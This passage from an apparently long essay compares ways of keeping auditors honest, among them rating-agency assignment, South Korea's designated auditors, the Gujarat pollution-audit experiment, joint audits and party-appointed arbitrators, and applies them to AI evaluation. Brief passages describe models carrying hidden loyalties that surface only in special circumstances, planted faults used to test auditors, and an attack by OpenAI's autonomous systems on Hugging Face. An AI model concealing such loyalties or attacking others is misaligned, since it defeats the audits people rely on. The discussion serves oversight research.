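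A lottery would have stopped issuers from shopping for the first rating. It would also have made rating models harder to exploit, because a bank would not know which agency's software to design its deal around.

The formula based on past accuracy would give agencies a reason to compete on quality. But a structured bond can take years to fail, and most failures come in the same downturn. In 2005, an agency that had rated every mortgage security AAA would have had an excellent record. A board that rewarded recent accuracy could therefore have sent more work to the most lenient agency just before the crash.

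The Senate passed the amendment by 64 votes to 35. *Amendment Ending Credit Rating Conflicts of Interests Passes Senate* (2010), from Senator Roger Wicker's office, lists two Republicans among the amendment's sponsors, Wicker and Charles Grassley. According to HousingWire, Grassley said the amendment would create "a firewall" between the issuer and the choice of agency.

Standard & Poor's objected that agencies would have less reason to compete and improve their methods, and that ratings would become more alike. This objection is weak, because agencies had been competing for issuers, and Becker and Milbourn found that more of this competition made ratings worse. The company's spokesman, quoted by ThinkAdvisor (2010), also warned that investors might think the government endorsed an assigned agency's ratings and rely on them too much. This warning is more serious, because investors had trusted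 AAA ratings too much even when banks chose the agencies, and an official assignment could have made them less careful.

The International Business Times' *Senate Wall Street reform bill hits credit raters* reported that Christopher Dodd, the Democrat who wrote the main bill, thought the proposal had merit but needed more study. Section 939F of the final law told the SEC to study the idea first, and JD Supra notes that it gave the SEC 24 months. The SEC then had to create an assignment system, but only as it judged "necessary or appropriate" in the public interest or to protect investors.

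The study appeared in December 2012, about five months late. It set out the costs and benefits of three options, which the law firm Orrick summarised as an assignment system, changes to an existing rule on sharing data, and new ways of paying agencies to encourage accuracy. It recommended that the SEC hold a roundtable where supporters and critics could discuss the findings, but did not recommend any one option. The SEC never adopted an assignment system.

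The change in wording explains much of this. The Senate's version would have created the board by default, but the final version required the SEC to decide that it was needed. Two and a half years after the vote, the SEC's staff were still proposing a meeting. Moore and his colleagues had described accounting firms defeating reform by waiting for public anger to fade, and the rating agencies benefited from a similar delay, whether or not they caused it.

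The SEC had adopted a milder remedy, the existing rule on sharing data, in December 2009 in *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2009). When a bank hires an agency to rate an asset-backed security, the information for the rating must go on a website that other registered agencies can use. According to a later SEC document, those agencies must certify that they will use the information only to determine or monitor ratings. Any of them can then publish a rating that the bank did not ask for.

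In principle this could expose generous ratings, as Egan-Jones seems to have done for corporate bonds. But investors paid Egan-Jones for its opinions, and the rule gives competing agencies no similar reason to use the website. An agency that uses it earns nothing from the bank for its work, and may annoy a bank that it hopes will hire it next time.

### South Korea's designated auditors

After an accounting fraud was exposed in 2015 at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering, a large South Korean shipbuilder, the government rewrote the law on company audits. Under the new system, described in the Financial Services Commission's *Revision to the Act on External Audit of Stock Companies* (2017), the commission, which is the country's financial regulator, would choose the auditor of every listed company for three years in every nine. The same rule applied to unlisted companies whose owners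 also managed them. A company could avoid this if official reviews of its audits had found no wrongdoing in the previous six years.

Designations under the rule began in 2019. A company chooses its auditor freely for six years and must then accept the regulator's choice for three. Within about four years, more than half of listed companies had a designated auditor, according to Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper.

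The client cannot dismiss a designated auditor for reporting a problem, although the auditor may still hope that the client will choose it later. Audits should also improve in the years when the client chooses its auditor, because that auditor knows a successor picked by the regulator will eventually take over its files.

Before the reform, researchers knew little about whether audits get worse when clients can hire and fire their auditors. The only earlier evidence Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021) could cite in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* was a laboratory experiment, so they studied South Korea, where the regulator had already been designating auditors for some companies.

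Evidence on the new system is mixed. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, looked for earnings smoothing, in which managers move profit between years to make results look steadier than they are. They found that designation was associated with better financial reporting by this and other measures. But a study the regulator commissioned from the Korean Accounting Association found no clear improvement, according to Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform*.

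Auditors required more corrections to clients' accounts after the reform. They may have been catching more errors and fraud, or they may have been too cautious, as companies complained, and the study could not establish which. Designation gives auditors a reason to be too cautious. They have less to fear from the client than from the regulator, which is more likely to punish them for missing a fraud than for objecting to honest accounts. As a result, they might approve fewer faulty accounts but also object to more honest ones.

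Studies that compare designated auditors with freely chosen ones may also miss part of the benefit of designation. If every auditor is more careful because a designated auditor might succeed them, audits will improve in both groups and the difference between them will stay small.

The increase in cost is much clearer. The average audit fee of a listed company rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million won in 2021, according to figures in Asia Business Daily. Some of this increase probably comes from designation, because a company that cannot choose another auditor has little power to bargain. But the reform also set standard hours for audits and required audits of companies' internal controls, so the figures do not show how much of the increase came from designation.

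Companies have won some changes to the reform, which the regulator announced in 2023. The Financial Services Commission's *FSC Plans to Improve Accounting Rules to Enhance Transparency and Stability* (2023) reported that experts generally thought accounting had become more transparent, while businesses doubted that the benefits exceeded the costs. According to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*, the accounting association had suggested letting companies choose their own auditor for nine years instead of six, because it found no difference in audit quality between the two. The regulator kept the six-year limit for most companies.

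Since May 2025, a company with outstanding governance has been able to postpone designation for three years. To qualify, it must score at least 800 out of 1,000 points on criteria such as the accounting expertise of its audit committee, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Periodic Designation System' Grace Period Criteria Revealed... 35-40 Sites Likely to Pass*. In September 2025 the regulator granted the postponement to three companies, including KB Financial Group. The option to postpone gives companies a reason to strengthen their audit committees, but a committee can appear stronger than it is, as Enron's did.

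Companies that could choose their own auditors again in 2023, after their designated terms ended, paid significantly lower fees. Choi Woon-youl, head of the Korean accountants' institute, said in June 2026 that designation had improved audits but that audit firms competed too hard on price once it ended. He suggested that firms that bid too low might lose their right to designated work, according to Metro (2026), a Seoul newspaper.

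The regulator is worried about audit quality, though lower fees could just mean that designated auditors had charged too much. Park (2026) reported in the newspaper Newsway that in October 2026 the regulator said it would examine the accounts of companies whose audit hours had fallen sharply. The reasons given were competition between audit firms and clients' demands for discounts because auditors now use AI. Edaily (2026) reported on 30 November that the regulator would reconsider the whole designation system from 2027, citing the rise in fees and research that has not confirmed that audits improved.

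South Korea took the choice of auditor away from clients for a third of the time. Auditors still have to please clients to win work in the other two thirds, so they may not want to finish a designated term with a reputation for severity.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested assigning auditors to firms in a setting where they could check the auditors' measurements. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air emissions and waste water, and sends the results to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

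The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. The regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. No audit firm could examine the same plant for more than three years in a row, so Gujarat already required rotation.

But the plant chose and paid the auditor, and nobody thought the system worked. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and both auditors and plants said a report could cost less than half that. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor about 40,000 rupees. At these prices, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

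The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to this kind of audit. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, which had to accept it.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study.
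- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited the plants in the study themselves.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-measurements.

To set the bonus, the researchers took the gap between an auditor's reading and the re-measurement for each pollutant, and divided it by the pollutant's standard deviation to make pollutants comparable. They averaged these gaps separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay remained 45,000 rupees, so the bonus added no cost.

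Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. Those plants' auditors had not been told to expect the checks, and the results did not affect their pay or go to the regulator. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

### Readings just below the limit

One of the pollutants was suspended particulate matter, the dust and droplets in a plant's exhaust, which had a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, with 73% in the narrow range between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself.

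The re-measurements put only 19% of plants in the narrow range and found that 59% exceeded the limit. If the cluster had an honest cause, they should have shown it too. For example, plants might have cleaned their exhaust just enough to comply, because cleaning costs money, or the government might have set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet.

The re-measurements also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. The auditors were most likely saving the cost of measuring by writing down a number that would not attract attention. Favouritism does not explain the difference, because an auditor had no reason to hide a low reading from the regulator.

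Under the new system, the share of plants that auditors placed just below the dust limit fell from 73% to 39%. The re-measured share was 14%, so assignment reduced false reporting without ending it. The results for all pollutants together were similar:

| System | Readings reported within the limit | Re-measured readings within the limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
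| Assigned auditor, fixed fee and re-measurement | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The difference measures false clearances, and the new system reduced it by about 80%. Under the old system, the average reading was 0.30 standard deviations too low, and the new system removed almost 70% of this error.

### The same auditors under both systems

The improvement might have come from better auditors joining the new system. The researchers could test this because some audit firms worked at both kinds of plant at the same time, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second.

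The same firms reported differently depending on who had chosen and paid them. They were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The pollution levels they reported were 0.13 standard deviations higher at the assigned plants. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in water, that difference is about 89% of the legal limit.

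This comparison is less conclusive about accuracy. When the researchers compared each firm's readings with the re-measurements, the firms were still more accurate at assigned plants, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). Fewer plants had both an audit reading and a re-measurement, so the estimate was less precise. The firms were still unlikely to be exaggerating pollution at assigned plants, because their readings there were slightly too low on average.

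The finding also bears on whether auditors mislead deliberately or through the unconscious bias that Bazerman and his colleagues described. An auditor is less likely to make a sincere error about a pollution reading than about an ambiguous accounting question, and one who invents a reading knows it. The misreporting in Gujarat seems to have been mainly deliberate, and auditors who had misreported for years improved as soon as their incentives changed. A similar reform might work less well where an audit depends more on judgement.

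### The fall in pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants from both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system, and most of the fall was in water pollution.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters. This makes sense because, once auditors began to report honestly, it was mainly the dirtiest plants that risked the regulator's harshest penalties, such as a closure notice or the loss of electricity. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than half faced these penalties less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

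The size of the fall is uncertain because it depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old system. When the researchers limit the influence of such readings, the fall shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They give good reason to believe the readings were real, since those plants had long records of violations.

Better information alone would not have been enough. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), which the researchers wrote for one of the experiment's funders, describes a separate test in which retired staff of the regulator roughly doubled inspections, from two a year to four. They found more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary results. The researchers suggest that an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty. An honest audit of an AI developer would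 likewise change little if nobody acted on an unfavourable report.

The researchers estimated that the new audit system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. They call these figures far from definitive.

### What the experiment could not separate

Duflo and colleagues simultaneously changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked, so the results show that the package worked, but not how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditors and how much from paying them differently. The sample was too small to test each part separately.

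There is some evidence about the other parts. Reported pollution at assigned plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although something else could have changed at the same time. Re-measurement may have had one too. When the colleges began checking plants under the old system, audit firms that had recently been checked at one of these plants became more accurate at the others, perhaps because they realised they could be checked again.

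The researchers doubted that any part would have worked well alone. If a central fund had paid the auditors but plants had still chosen them, plants could have looked for a lenient one. If auditors had been assigned but without a fixed fee, the price might not have covered the cost of the measurements. And a well-paid, randomly assigned auditor whose work nobody checked could have kept the money and invented the readings, or taken a bribe from the plant. These arguments are convincing, but the experiment did not test them, so Gujarat is not evidence that changing only who pays an AI auditor, or only who picks it, would work.

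The old system was also unusually bad. Many auditors were charging less than an audit cost them, so there was a lot of room for improvement. Audits of large companies are better, so a similar reform there would probably achieve less. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the people re-measuring might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

The researchers suggest assignments of more than a year for work such as financial auditing, where auditors need time to learn about a client, and the same would apply to AI auditing.

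### Re-measuring an AI audit

The Gujarat system worked partly because the auditors were easy to check. A second team could visit the same chimney a few days later and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. If an auditor's readings were repeatedly far from the second team's, the auditor was probably at fault. Only some kinds of finding in an AI audit can be checked this way.

The simplest check would be to repeat the auditor's tests on the same model. Suppose an auditor reports that a model gave dangerous answers to 10 of 1,000 prompts, and a second team repeats the test and counts 30. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 500 times, so someone should ask the auditor to explain it. The developer would have to preserve the exact version the auditor tested, because even a small update could change the results. The second team could also run the same tests,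 unannounced, on the public version to check that the developer had released the model it submitted for audit.

In DeAngelo's formula, repeating a test checks *r*, the chance that an auditor reports what it finds, but it is a much weaker check on *d*, the chance that the auditor finds a problem at all. If a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 random prompts has a 90% chance of missing it. A second test of the same size would probably miss it too, and both teams would wrongly clear the model. Using more prompts would help find faults that are merely rare, but it would not help much with a hidden loyalty that appears only in special circumstances, like those in Lamerton and Roger's experiment.

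This would make an accuracy bonus risky. In Gujarat, the re-measurement was close enough to the truth that auditors could earn more by matching it. If AI auditors earned more for agreeing with a second team, they would earn the most by running the standard tests that team was likely to run. An auditor that found a fault by an original method would look inaccurate and might lose money, even though its finding was the most useful one in the process.

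Planting faults might be a better way to check *d*. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which the person who hires a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. They thought re-measurement was a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution varies naturally. For AI, Rahman's proposal may be more useful. Someone could train a hidden fault into a copy of a model and give the copy to an auditor, as Anthropic did with its four teams. An auditor that reports six of ten planted faults has an audit quality of about 60% by DeAngelo's definition, at least for faults of that kind.

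The auditor must not know which models contain a planted fault, or it could report those and stay silent about real ones. The planted faults would also have to resemble real faults, which is difficult because there is no known case of a deliberate hidden loyalty to copy. The person planting them would need permission to retrain a copy of the developer's model, which is more access than most auditors have now.

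Much of an AI audit depends on judgment rather than testing, such as whether a developer's security is adequate or whether its staff follow its safety policy. If a second team read the same documents, interviewed the same people and reached a different conclusion, that would not show which team was wrong. The second team could still establish whether the first had seen a document and left it out of its report, so an AI auditor would need to keep a record of everything it examined.

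Someone would also have to repeat the AI auditors' measurements. Gujarat could use engineering colleges that had the right equipment and did not compete for the same audits. If the few capable AI evaluators checked one another, each would have a reason to be lenient with evaluators that might later check its work.

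## Reviewers named by opposing sides

A second reviewer can also work alongside the first, instead of checking the results afterwards. French law requires this for many company audits, although the company chooses both auditors. In international arbitration, a private alternative to suing in court, the opposing sides usually each name one member of a three-person panel, and a neutral chair presides.

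### Joint audits in France and Denmark

In a joint audit, two firms audit the same accounts and sign a single report. French companies generally need two auditors if they publish consolidated accounts, which combine a parent company's figures with those of its subsidiaries. The firms divide the work, for example by subsidiary or type of asset, and each reviews what the other has done. Both sign the whole opinion, including the parts based on the other firm's work.

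France and Denmark adopted joint audits in the 1930s to make auditors more competent and more independent, according to *Institutionally Sustaining or Abandoning Mandatory Joint Audits*, a comparison of the two countries. In the 1980s large audit networks tried to get around the rule, which brought them into conflict with local firms. France kept its rule. In Denmark, people had begun to call second auditors who contributed little "lunch auditors". *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*, a summary by the French audit regulator H2A, notes that the term persisted even though such cases were apparently not widespread.

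After a major scandal at a listed company, the Danish parliament voted in 2001 to make the second auditor optional from 2005. The share of listed companies with only one auditor rose from 68% that year to 98% in 2019. Companies evidently thought a second auditor was not worth the fee, though their investors might have disagreed.

In DeAngelo's terms, a second auditor should help more with discovering breaches than with reporting them. Suppose each auditor alone would discover 70% of breaches and report half of those, for an audit quality of 35%. If they miss breaches independently, together they discover 91%. If they also decide independently whether to report, the chance that at least one of them reports a breach rises to 58%. But the same company hired both, and if whatever keeps one auditor quiet also keeps the other quiet, the chance is only about 46%.

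A company with two auditors can also try to set one against the other. If one auditor objects to an accounting treatment, managers can point out that the other accepts it. Lobo et al. (2013) call this risk internal opinion shopping, and also warn that the two firms may not share enough information. Danish opponents of joint audits had also raised the risk of opinion shopping. It may be less of a problem in France, where auditors serve six-year terms and a company cannot easily replace the stricter one partway through.

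Adding a second auditor may not even help uncover more problems. Deng, Lu and colleagues modelled a joint audit by one big firm and one small one in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (2014), and found that it can produce weaker evidence because each firm relies on the other's work.

As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose a company's accounts contain a serious error, each $1 million of audit work halves the chance of missing it, and an auditor that misses it can expect to lose $60 million. A firm working alone keeps going as long as the next $1 million cuts its expected loss by more than $1 million. It stops after spending $5 million, when the chance of missing the error is about 3%. If two firms share the loss equally, each has only $30 million at stake, so the same work is worth half as much to the firm that does it. They stop after spending $4 million between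 them, and the chance of missing the error doubles to about 6%.

This result is awkward for regulators who hope joint audits will help smaller firms compete with the Big Four, because that requires pairing big firms with small ones.

The evidence from real audits is not encouraging either. Danish companies with joint audits paid higher fees between 2002 and 2010, but their accruals showed no clear sign of better auditing. Large French companies have accruals similar to those of their European peers, and may be slightly more likely to narrowly beat earnings benchmarks. Lobo et al. cite evidence that voluntary joint audits in Sweden are associated with higher audit quality, but a company that volunteers for a second auditor probably has less to hide.

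*Joint Audit* (Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the research and found limited support for the claim that joint audits improve quality, and somewhat more for the claim that they raise costs. The European Commission considered requiring joint audits across the EU but dropped the idea, partly because of Denmark's experience. Although the two auditors would still have the same client, H2A reports a more hopeful conclusion, that joint audits can help if regulators make sure the auditors are competent and different from each other in practice.

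### One member each and a neutral chair

Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, explains that in the usual arbitration procedure each opposing party names one arbitrator, and then either the parties or those two arbitrators choose the chair. Companies use such panels for contract disputes. Foreign investors also use them to claim compensation from governments under investment treaties, a practice called investment arbitration. All three arbitrators are supposed to be impartial, including the two the parties named.

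The United States and Britain used this arrangement in the Jay Treaty of 1794 to settle claims from the War of Independence. It was meant to prevent bias, since neither side trusted the other's courts or wanted a panel made up entirely of foreigners.

In theory, a neutral chair can cancel out the bias of the two sides' nominees. Suppose an investor's nominee would award $80 million, the government's nominee would award $10 million, and the chair thinks $40 million is right. The investor's nominee prefers $40 million to $10 million, and the government's nominee prefers it to $80 million, so the chair can always get a majority for $40 million. The result would be the same if the investor's nominee wanted to award $200 million.

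Real panels also deliberate for months, however, and many chairs want a unanimous award, so a stubborn nominee may be able to bargain the figure up or down. This gives each party a reason to name a partisan. The arbitrator Juan Fernández-Armesto, whom Rogers cites, compares the choice to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties would prefer that each name someone impartial, but each names a partisan to protect itself in case the other does.

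A panel without a chair is more fragile. In 1903 a tribunal of six, three from each side, settled the boundary between Alaska and Canada, whose foreign affairs Britain still handled. Among the American members, Elihu Root was Secretary of War and George Turner had publicly endorsed the American position. President Theodore Roosevelt sent them "personal and confidential" instructions about the result he wanted. The tribunal would have deadlocked if every member had voted with his own side, but Lord Alverstone, the English judge on the British side, voted with the Americans, so the side with the more partisan nominees won.

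Governments have also put pressure on nominees in more recent cases with a neutral chair. In one, the United States won a dispute with Loewen, a Canadian funeral company. The American nominee later recalled meeting Department of Justice officials before he accepted the job. They told him that if the United States lost, "we could lose NAFTA", the North American trade agreement.

### Who writes the dissents

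Arbitrators deliberate in private, so outsiders can mainly tell how an individual member leaned when that member writes a separate opinion. Albert Jan van den Berg, a prominent arbitrator, collected these opinions from about 150 published awards and decisions in investment cases. *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent* (van den Berg, 2015) restates his finding that a party's nominee wrote separately in 34 cases, or 22%, and that the nominating party had lost in all 34.

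If the winner's nominee and the loser's nominee had been equally likely to dissent, the chance of all 34 dissents coming from the loser's nominee would be about one in 17 billion. Some dissents may have had the same author, so they may not be fully independent, but luck is not a serious explanation. The pattern also appears outside investment disputes. Rogers cites a count from the International Chamber of Commerce, which administers many commercial cases. In 2001, all 22 of its dissents with an identifiable author favoured the party that had named that author.

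Van den Berg was also struck by how minor some of the disagreements were. In a case between Jordan and the Italian construction company Salini, the majority split the costs of one stage equally. Jordan's nominee wrote separately that the investors should have paid two thirds.

Rogers objects that van den Berg treated every separate opinion as a dissent, even when its author agreed with the result. In a hotel company's case against Egypt, for instance, Egypt's nominee agreed with the entire award and expressed doubt only about compounding the interest every quarter. Such an opinion may even help the winner by making the award harder to challenge. The law professor Sergio Puig made a similar count and found no opinion that went against the author's own side, but he could not tell whom 19 of the 54 opinions favoured.

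Rogers also points out that about four fifths of the awards were unanimous. This is a good argument against the view that nominees are simply advocates, since the loser's nominee would then dissent every time. But unanimity does not show that the nominees were impartial, because a nominee who expects to be outvoted can offer to sign the award in return for lower damages.

A larger and more recent count, Peinhardt and Miller's *Dissenting for career advancement* (2026), found a weaker pattern among 472 arbitrators in investment cases completed by 2022. Only 14% of cases had a dissent. First dissents by investors' nominees favoured investors 70% of the time, and first dissents by governments' nominees favoured governments 76% of the time. Peinhardt and Miller suggest that their results may differ from van den Berg's because the two studies used different cases or classified the opinions differently.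 Both counts show nominees leaning towards the side that named them, but van den Berg's figure of 100% probably overstates how reliably they do.

Peinhardt and Miller also looked at dissenters' later work in investment cases, which they divided into six roles, such as chair, lawyer or nominee of one side. An arbitrator's next roles were 19 percentage points more likely to be as an investor's nominee after a dissent that favoured investors, and 27 points more likely to be as a government's nominee after one that favoured governments. Dissenters of both kinds were less likely to become chairs.

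A dissent may therefore attract future clients by showing whose side an arbitrator is likely to take, while reducing the arbitrator's chances of being chosen as chair, the most trusted job on the panel. But the researchers stress that these results are correlations. An arbitrator with strong views about investment law would tend both to dissent and to attract clients who share those views, even if nobody hired on the basis of dissents. An earlier study by the political scientist Anton Strezhnev, which Rogers describes, also found that dissenters chaired fewer panels, but it found no link between dissents and later work as a nominee.

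There is less reason to think these leanings distort the final awards. Kapeliuk (2010), in *The Repeat Appointment Factor*, examined decisions involving the most frequently appointed investment arbitrators and found no evidence of bias. Both results could be true, since a panel can reach a fair award even if two of its members lean in opposite directions.

### Do parties find allies or create them?

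Defenders of party appointment say the dissents may be sincere, because a party will look for an arbitrator whose published views suit its case. Charles Brower, an American arbitrator who has written many dissents, attributes them to a "shared outlook" with the party rather than to dependence on it. Van den Berg answers that a shared outlook might explain some of the dissents, but surely not all of them. Yet it could explain all of them if parties are good at choosing arbitrators.

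Puig (2016), in *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, distinguishes a selection effect, in which parties choose arbitrators who already agree with them, from an affiliation effect, in which being chosen makes arbitrators more sympathetic to the party that chose them. Records of past disputes cannot separate the two, because parties never choose their arbitrators at random. A reform that hides the name of the appointing party could reduce an affiliation effect but would not change views that an arbitrator already held.

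Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, therefore ran an experiment. They asked arbitration professionals to imagine sitting on the panel for a short hypothetical dispute and to say how the parties should divide the costs of the arbitration. They randomly told some participants that one of the parties had appointed them, and others that the appointment was blind, meaning they could not know who had chosen them. The dispute was otherwise the same.

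Among 266 participants, those who believed a party had appointed them were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other party pay. No party had selected them for their views, so selection cannot explain the difference. The difference appeared even though nobody paid them for a favourable answer and no future appointment depended on one.

Arbitrators have wide discretion over costs, so the experiment left more room for bias than a question with a clearer legal answer would have. Participants also answered alone, and Puig acknowledges that the result does not show how one member's bias affects a whole panel's decision. Susan Franck, another researcher who runs experiments with arbitrators, has objected that answering a survey for half an hour is very different from working on a case for two or three years. The extra time could reduce bias by letting arbitrators reconsider a first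 impression, or increase it by letting them grow attached to a side.

An earlier experiment deceived its participants to avoid the problem of hypothetical questions. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) studied psychologists and psychiatrists who advise American courts on how dangerous an offender is. In many trials, the prosecution hires one expert and the defence hires another.

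Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how the researchers set up the deception. They offered free training in two standard tests to experts who would return later to score case files for $100 each. The PCL-R measures psychopathy and relies heavily on the expert's judgement, while the Static-99 estimates the risk that a sex offender will reoffend. Of the 118 experts who took the training, 108 came back three weeks later. A retired lawyer talked with them for about 15 minutes, telling some that he worked for the prosecution and others that he worked for the defence. They all then scored the same three main files, taken from real past cases. Only four guessed that the job was fake.

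Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution gave the same offenders higher scores than experts who believed they were working for the defence. On the PCL-R, which runs from 0 to 40, the difference averaged about three points. The largest effects reached 0.85 standard deviations. At that size, if scores are normally distributed, about 80% of the prosecution's experts would score an offender higher than the average defence expert would.

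The researchers also compared every possible pair of opposing experts, as a court might see them. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher than the defence's expert. Measurement error alone would produce a gap that large in that direction less than 3% of the time. In research settings, where neither expert has a side, the two scores are within two points of each other 92% of the time.

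The effect was smaller on the Static-99. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* attributes this to the test's more structured format, which leaves less to the expert's judgement. So a fixed procedure seems to reduce the bias without removing it.

Murrie and colleagues' experiment answers the selection objection more convincingly than the arbitration experiment does, because its experts thought the work was real and the researchers, not a lawyer looking for a sympathetic witness, assigned them to sides. The arbitration experiment is more relevant to how judges behave, since arbitrators decide cases and expert witnesses only give evidence. Both are consistent with the earlier experiments in which people playing auditors adopted their clients' view. However, Murrie's experts did not expect a hostile lawyer to question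 them about their scores, and that prospect might make a real witness more careful.

When the researchers later sent the experts the results, most thought the bias affected other people but not themselves. Those in public jobs suspected private practitioners, and older and younger experts suspected each other.

Selection can also matter. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, a survey of 206 forensic psychologists, found that those who opposed the death penalty more strongly were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases. Experts can therefore sort themselves between the sides before any lawyer chooses one. The experiments show that affiliation adds to any bias from selection, but they do not show which effect is larger.

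### Blind appointment

Puig's preferred remedy is to let the parties keep choosing arbitrators without the arbitrators finding out who chose them. An institution would collect each party's choice and send the invitations without naming the party. Each side would still have someone it trusted on the panel, but the arbitrators would not know which side to feel grateful to. If the experimental result carried over to real cases, this could remove a large bias with little effort.

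Blinding does not stop each side from choosing arbitrators who already share its views, and it might even encourage this, since a party that can no longer count on an arbitrator's loyalty has more reason to look for one who agrees with it. An arbitrator whom only investors have ever appointed can also guess who made the latest appointment, and lawyers on both sides must avoid hinting at it throughout the case. Blinding would also do less than it seems to weaken the incentive to please a particular client, because an arbitrator known for favouring investors can expect more work from investors in general.

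Few parties seem to want it. The International Institute for Conflict Prevention and Resolution, an American body that administers arbitrations, already offers a "screened" procedure of this kind. But according to International Arbitration's *Screening Arbitrator Appointments* (2017), a law firm's article, there was no known reported case of its use.

### Appointment by an institution

A more radical proposal is to take the choice away from the parties. Jan Paulsson, another well-known arbitrator, argues that letting parties appoint arbitrators creates a moral hazard, and the Netherlands dropped the practice from its 2019 model investment treaty. Members of a United Nations working group have discussed ending it more widely or replacing the panels with a permanent court.

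Arbitral institutions already make appointments in about a quarter of cases, though mainly when a party fails to name anyone or the two sides cannot agree on a chair. Van den Berg favours a compromise called the list procedure, in which an institution proposes names and the parties state their preferences. In American disputes between brokerages and their customers, each side similarly strikes some names from a randomly generated list. Under such a system, nobody on the panel is one party's own choice, but a brokerage that arbitrates often will know far more about the listed names than a customer who does it once.

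Giving both sides the same information can also distort rulings. Klement and Neeman (2013), in *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?*, analysed what happens when parties can see how arbitrators have ruled before. An arbitrator who wants more work must avoid looking biased to either side. After correctly ruling for investors in four cases, the arbitrator may rule for the government in the fifth to keep a balanced record, even if the investor is right again. Independence from each party separately is therefore not enough if the arbitrator still needs the approval of both.

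The parties mostly want to keep their choice. In a 2017 survey by the law firm Berwin Leighton Paisner, which Rogers cites, 79% of respondents said that naming an arbitrator gave a party more confidence in the process, and 66% wanted to keep the practice. Only 7% had a lot of confidence in institutions' ability to make good appointments. As with companies' views on rotation, this is better evidence of what the parties like than of what produces accurate decisions. But the parties' preferences matter more in arbitration, which depends on losers accepting the result. Brower argues in *The Death of the Two-Headed Nightingale* that the right to choose is part of what makes an award legitimate to the parties.

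Some governments also distrust whoever would make the appointments. South Africa warned the United Nations working group that countries would use political power to compete for control of the few seats on a permanent investment court. An institution that makes appointments would need protection from such pressure.

Rogers would keep party appointment but acknowledge that nominees are not neutral in the same way as the chair. She compares them to a devil's advocate, someone a group asks to argue against its emerging view. Small panels of colleagues who value courtesy and consensus can settle on an answer too early, and a nominee sympathetic to the losing argument will make sure the others consider it. She would still forbid nominees from passing confidential deliberations to the party that named them, as Slovenia's nominee allegedly did in a border dispute with Croatia.

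This account of what a biased reviewer can contribute is persuasive, and it explains why two opposed nominees might find more problems than two auditors hired by the same company would. But it depends on the opponents having opposite interests in the matter under review. Each nominee will look for weaknesses in the other side's case, but neither has much reason to raise a fact that would embarrass both parties, so the chair may never hear of it.

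## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

AI developers today invite the evaluators who examine them, and no opposing party appoints any. The developer negotiates what the evaluators may see and can usually remove material from what they publish, although some evaluators refuse the developer's money. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few of these evaluators work inside their companies, which people in the field call embedded evaluation.

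In September, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

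### METR at Anthropic

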